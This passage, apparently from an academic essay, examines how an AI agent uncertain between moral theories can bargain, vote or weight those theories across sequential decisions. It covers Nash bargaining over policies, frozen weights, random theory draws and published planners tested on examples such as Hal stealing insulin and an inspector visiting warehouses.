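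Combining theories on each trajectory can also violate plan dominance. Suppose one policy has an equal chance of yielding 4 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, or the reverse, while another always yields 1 on both. If the agent multiplies the two values on each trajectory and then averages the products, it gets 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so it chooses the second. It avoids a risk that neither theory gives it reason to avoid, even though the first policy has an expected value of 2 on each theory, twice that of the second.

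The result can also depend on whether the agent uses the plain product or the credence-weighted one, a choice that doesn't matter for policies. With equal credences, the credence-weighted product is the square root of the plain product, so both formulas rank any two pairs of expected values in the same order. They can disagree when the agent calculates the product for each outcome and then averages. Suppose the agent can toss a coin that leads to 2 on both theories or 1 on both, or take a safe option worth 2 on theory 1 and 1.2 on theory 2.

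| Method | Toss | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Product of expected values | 2.25 | **2.4** |
| Average product | **2.5** | 2.4 |
| Average square root of the product | 1.5 | **1.55** |

The agent also has to keep track of what it has already gained. Suppose it must choose between option A, which gains 3 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and option B, which gains 1 and 2. If it starts from nothing, the products are 3 and 2, so it takes A. If it has already gained 5 on theory 1 and nothing on theory 2, the products of the totals are 8 × 1 = 8 and 6 × 2 = 12, so it takes B. The usual Bellman equation therefore no longer works, as the *Practical Guide* points out, because the agent can't value the future without knowing its past gains. It can add its running totals to the state, but this multiplies the number of states. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with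 Generative Flow Models* (2022) adds that finding the set of policies that could be best under this criterion requires keeping track of the whole distribution of possible totals instead of just their averages.

If the agent's state includes its running totals and its credences don't change, it is dynamically consistent, because it maximises the expected value of one number per trajectory. Its memory even helps in Hall and colleagues' bus simulation, where the method that scored actual totals compensated a zone for earlier bad luck and left much less inequality at the end of the week. This compensation is fair to passengers, who have a complaint if they were left waiting, but it may not make sense for moral theories, which have no such complaint. If last year's grant to an animal charity did unexpectedly well, that is hardly a reason to give less to animals this year.

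### Carrying out a bargain one action at a time

Choosing a policy avoids these problems and allows trades between decisions. A Nash bargain over policies also satisfies plan dominance, because any policy that was better on every theory would have a higher Nash product. Voting and normalisation can also benefit from being applied to policies. In Gustafsson's case of the new moral argument, an agent that applies the Borda rule or range normalisation once to its four plans, instead of after the news, chooses the plan of always going Down, which is better on both theories.

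The drawback is that the agent seems to need to remember and follow a plan for its whole future. But if it can mix policies, that is, choose between them at random, it can usually carry out a Nash bargain using only a fixed weight for each theory.

Let xᵢ be the expected value of the bargain on theory i, dᵢ the fallback and pᵢ the agent's credence. The bargain maximises the credence-weighted product of the gains xᵢ − dᵢ, and so also the logarithm of that product, which is Σᵢ pᵢ log(xᵢ − dᵢ). Now suppose the agent follows some other policy, worth vᵢ on theory i, with a tiny probability ε, and keeps to the bargain otherwise. The logarithm changes by approximately

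ε Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − xᵢ) / (xᵢ − dᵢ).

This can't be positive, because the bargain was already the best available. No policy can therefore beat the bargain on a weighted sum in which theory i has the weight

wᵢ = pᵢ / (xᵢ − dᵢ),

which is the agent's credence divided by the gain over the fallback. The agent can calculate these weights once, freeze them and use the weighted sum of the theories' rewards as an ordinary reward function. It then chooses one action at a time. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the more general result mentioned earlier, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum if the agent can mix policies.

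The agent doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories before bargaining, because the bargain determines one. The value of one unit on theory 1, measured in units on theory 2, is the gain on theory 2 divided by the gain on theory 1. If we multiplied all of theory 1's scores by a thousand, its gain would be a thousand times larger and its weight a thousand times smaller.

We can check this with Jenny's joint bargain to let two people die and fund the extinction work. It was worth 9 on each theory and the fallback was −10, so both gains are 19. With equal credences, both weights are 0.5/19, so a unit counts the same on both theories. Once she has let the two people die, she compares the donations. Funding the extinction work is better by 19 units on theory 1 and worse by 1 on theory 2, so she funds it. Under a fresh bargain, she would have tossed a coin. If her credence in theory 1 were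 0.8, its weight would be four times as large as theory 2's, and she would make the same choices.

### Where frozen weights fail

When the bargain is to randomise between options, those options always tie under the frozen weights, so the weights alone don't determine how often to choose each one. In the original choice between Up and Down, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and the worst-case fallback, the bargain was to go Up with probability 0.6. The gains are 0.6 on theory 1 and 1.2 on theory 2, so the weights are 0.6/0.6 = 1 and 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. Up is better than Down by one unit on theory 1 and worse by three on theory 2, so their weighted scores are equal. If the agent broke the tie by always going Up, there would be no gain on theory 2, so it has to store the probabilities as well as the weights.

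*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a way to do this for a system that writes a statement on behalf of people who disagree. The algorithm first finds the lottery over complete texts that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities. It does this by repeatedly weighting each person by one divided by their current expected utility, which is the formula above with equal credences and a fallback of zero. The system then writes the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token with the probability that the lottery gives to that continuation, given the text so far, so the step-by-step choices reproduce the original lottery.

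The running time is proportional to nmL + nm/ε + m, where n is the number of people, m the number of complete texts, L their length and ε the permitted error. This is manageable when there are few texts, but their number grows exponentially with length. Four options for each of ten tokens give more than a million texts.

The tie helps a donor who has already tossed a coin stick to the result. Her bargain gives each theory an expected gain of 0.5, so both weights are 1 and each charity scores 1. A second toss that used up 1 per cent of her budget would score only 0.99, so she accepts the first result.

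Fixed weights have a more serious limit when the agent never randomises. Suppose it has three policies, worth 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on the two theories. With a fallback of 0 and equal credences, the compromise has a product of 16 and the other two have products of 0, so the agent should compromise. But no pair of fixed weights ranks the compromise first. With equal weights, the other two policies each total 10 and the compromise only 8, and unequal weights favour one of the other two even more. If the agent could toss a coin between those two, it would expect 5 on each theory, which is better than the compromise on both. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that mixing can achieve fairer results than any single policy that doesn't randomise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov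 Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the agent never needs to mix more policies than there are objectives, so two are enough for two theories.

The weights also depend on the fallback. If the fallback in the choice between Up and Down is worth 0 on both theories, the bargain is to go Down for certain, and a unit on theory 1 is worth one unit on theory 2 instead of two. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that a designer has to specify this fallback but usually leaves it implicit. Bargaining therefore requires the designer to choose a fallback instead of an exchange rate, and the fallback may be easier to defend.

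### Resolute choice and its critics

An agent that bargains once and keeps to the result is making a resolute choice. Gustafsson objects to a resolute version of My Favourite Theory because the agent would ignore new moral evidence and its plans would always depend on one privileged moment. Both objections may also apply to an agent that bargains once.

The first objection succeeds against My Favourite Theory. In the new argument's case, theory 1's best plan is to take the action it ranks highest in each event, which is Up if the news favours theory 1 and Down if it favours theory 2. An agent that commits to this plan obeys theory 1 whatever it learns about which theory is more plausible.

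A bargain over policies is different, because the policies can specify how to respond to evidence. By the same regrouping as in the proof for fixed exchange rates, the weight of theory i after the agent learns e is proportional to

P(i | e) / (xᵢ − dᵢ).

Only the gain in the denominator stays fixed, while the credence changes with the evidence. In Gustafsson's case, the gains are equal by symmetry, so a unit is worth the same on both theories. The agent's choice then depends on how strong the argument is.

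| Credences after the news | Score for Up | Score for Down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in the favoured theory, 0.4 in the other | 3.4 | **4** | Down |
| 0.8 in the favoured theory, 0.2 in the other | **4.2** | 4 | Up |

After hearing the weaker argument, the agent takes it into account but goes Down because the argument isn't strong enough to justify the risk. The agent does follow the stronger argument. This seems to answer the first objection well for evidence that the agent can foresee.

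The original bargain doesn't cover evidence that nobody foresaw. If an agent discovers a new moral theory, the bargain assigns that theory no gain and so no weight. Bargaining again from scratch would not be dynamically inconsistent, because the agent has learned something its plan did not allow for, but it could still undo a half-completed trade. A more cautious agent would keep the rates between the old theories and settle only the rate for the new one, though it would still need some way to choose that rate.

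Frozen weights also weaken the second objection. Once the agent has set its exchange rate, it scores its present options using its present credences and ignores the expected value its plan had at the start. The past affects the result only through the rate. The rate is also part of the agent's preferences, so the agent doesn't have to act against them. Having to do so is what makes resolute choice hard to understand. Gustafsson thinks even an arbitrary constant rate may be worth accepting. If so, a rate set by a bargain at an arbitrary starting point is at least no worse.

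Part of the objection remains, because different starting points can lead to different choices, as when Jenny hears about the $1 million too late to make a joint bargain. An agent also has to remember the result of an earlier coin toss, and theories with different discount rates still raise the problem of rule by the first period. In these cases, two agents with the same credences and options can act differently because they began to plan at different times.

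### Drawing a theory once or at every step

The importance of choosing policies is especially clear when an agent picks a theory at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and does what that theory ranks highest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the result the random dictator point and suggest it as a possible fallback for bargaining. It is also the Nash solution when two theories disagree about two options and the fallback is the worst case. An agent that bargains again over such options at every step is therefore in effect picking a theory at random each time.

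Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 per cent in a theory that favours a disastrous, irreversible action, which is available at every step. If the agent draws a theory once and keeps to it, the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, however long it operates. If it makes an independent draw at each of n steps, the chance is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of steps | Chance of disaster with one draw | Chance of disaster with a draw at every step |
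|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.995% |

Repeated draws give a theory far more influence than the agent's credence in it warrants when the theory favours something quick and irreversible, and far less when it favours a project that needs sustained effort. For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and time for only ten steps, and each theory values only the completion of its own ten-step project. With one draw, each project has a 50 per cent chance of completion. With a draw at every step, each has a chance of 1 in 1,024, so repeated draws are much worse according to both theories.

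*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a single policy can reproduce the distribution of trajectories produced by choosing randomly between two policies, so randomising at every step isn't the cause of the problem. In the ten-step case, the agent can choose a project at random on the first step and then repeat its previous action. Its later choices must then depend on its earlier ones, which isn't possible if the agent combines its theories afresh at each step.

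Drawing a theory only once may seem too rigid if the agent's credences are likely to change. The agent could instead draw a number between 0 and 1 at the start, keep it, and follow the dangerous theory only when its credence in that theory was above the number. If that credence never rose above 0.2 per cent, the total chance of disaster would not exceed 0.2 per cent, even if the credence changed every day.

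### A planner that looks back from each outcome

Kolker and colleagues built a planner that uses both policies and trajectories. It first searches for deterministic policies that no other deterministic policy dominates. It then compares them using what the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, judging a decision by imagining how one would look back on it from each possible outcome.

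For every trajectory that a policy might produce, the planner constructs an argument that the policy was right. A rival policy's trajectory counts against that argument, on a particular theory, if it turns out better on that theory and the rival policy was also expected to do better from the start. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, it may regret passing up the chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was reasonable when it chose.

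For each policy, the planner multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the number of successful objections to it and adds up the results. The total is the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest one. This seems a sensible way to consider what actually happens without judging a policy by bad luck.

The test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each 10-minute step he goes without insulin. If he has taken Carla's, she has a 10 per cent chance of dying in each step. One theory counts only Hal's welfare, another counts only Carla's, and a third forbids stealing. The theories have priority ranks instead of credences, and theories can share a rank.

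| Theories | Hal's best policy | Non-acceptability | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal priority | Steal | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 | 53 ms |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 | 66 ms |
| Both and the ban on stealing, equal priority | Steal | 0.237 | 70 ms |

These times are short because the problem is tiny. It has 286 state-time pairs, and the search found at most eight undominated policies. The planner compares the arguments for each trajectory, and the number of trajectories can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory needed to do the same. They recommend the planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

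A weakness of the scoring is that an objection counts fully, however improbable the trajectory it comes from. Splitting a rival's good outcome into two slightly different ones can double the number of objections, even though the rival is no better. The Borda rule is similarly sensitive to splitting an option.

### Voting over every policy at once

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) combine the reward functions of several people, but their method would also work for moral theories. They wanted a rule that did not depend on the scale of anyone's rewards. Borda voting over policies has this property, but there are far too many policies to count.

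They solve this by describing each policy by how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state. The set of all policies, including those that randomise, then forms a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. For each person, they measure the share of the solid's volume that a given policy beats, instead of counting the policies it beats. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares over everyone. They also propose a max-quantile rule, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, and prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

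They tested these rules on the problem with 243 states and 6 actions, in which an inspector watches over five warehouses but can visit only one at a time. Each warehouse can be normal, at risk or in trouble. In one version, each of five people cares about a different warehouse, and the scales of their rewards vary at random. Inequality between them, measured by the Gini index (where 0 is perfect equality), was as follows.

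| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Add up the rewards | 0.439 |
| Help the worst-off person first | 0.286 |
| Borda by volume | 0.023 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 |

Adding up the rewards almost ignored one person, just as an arbitrary exchange rate can leave a theory with almost no influence.

Each voting rule took less than ten minutes on this problem, but estimating the volumes first required half a million random policies and up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. Some related rules are much harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the policy that is best for the largest number of people is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and that even a good approximation is hard to find. They say their approach will need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions.

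Duplicate options are still a problem when the rule measures volume. Suppose an agent has a single state and two actions, and two theories each favour a different one. The max-quantile rule takes each action half the time. If the designer adds a copy of the first action, more of the shape's volume lies where the agent often takes that action or its copy, and the rule takes one or the other 71 per cent of the time.

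Neither team tested what happens if the agent runs the planner again partway through. Fewer or different policies would remain, so the volumes and the possible objections would change, and the agent might abandon its plan. Alamdari and colleagues' agent could avoid this by keeping its weights fixed. Its policies can randomise and their method can always return a Pareto-optimal one, so the chosen policy maximises some fixed weighted sum, though other policies may tie with it. The agent would then need to do the computationally demanding calculation only once. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because they think randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions. They also point out that a search limited to policies that are best for some set of weights could miss the one their method would choose. Their agent may therefore have to store its whole plan.
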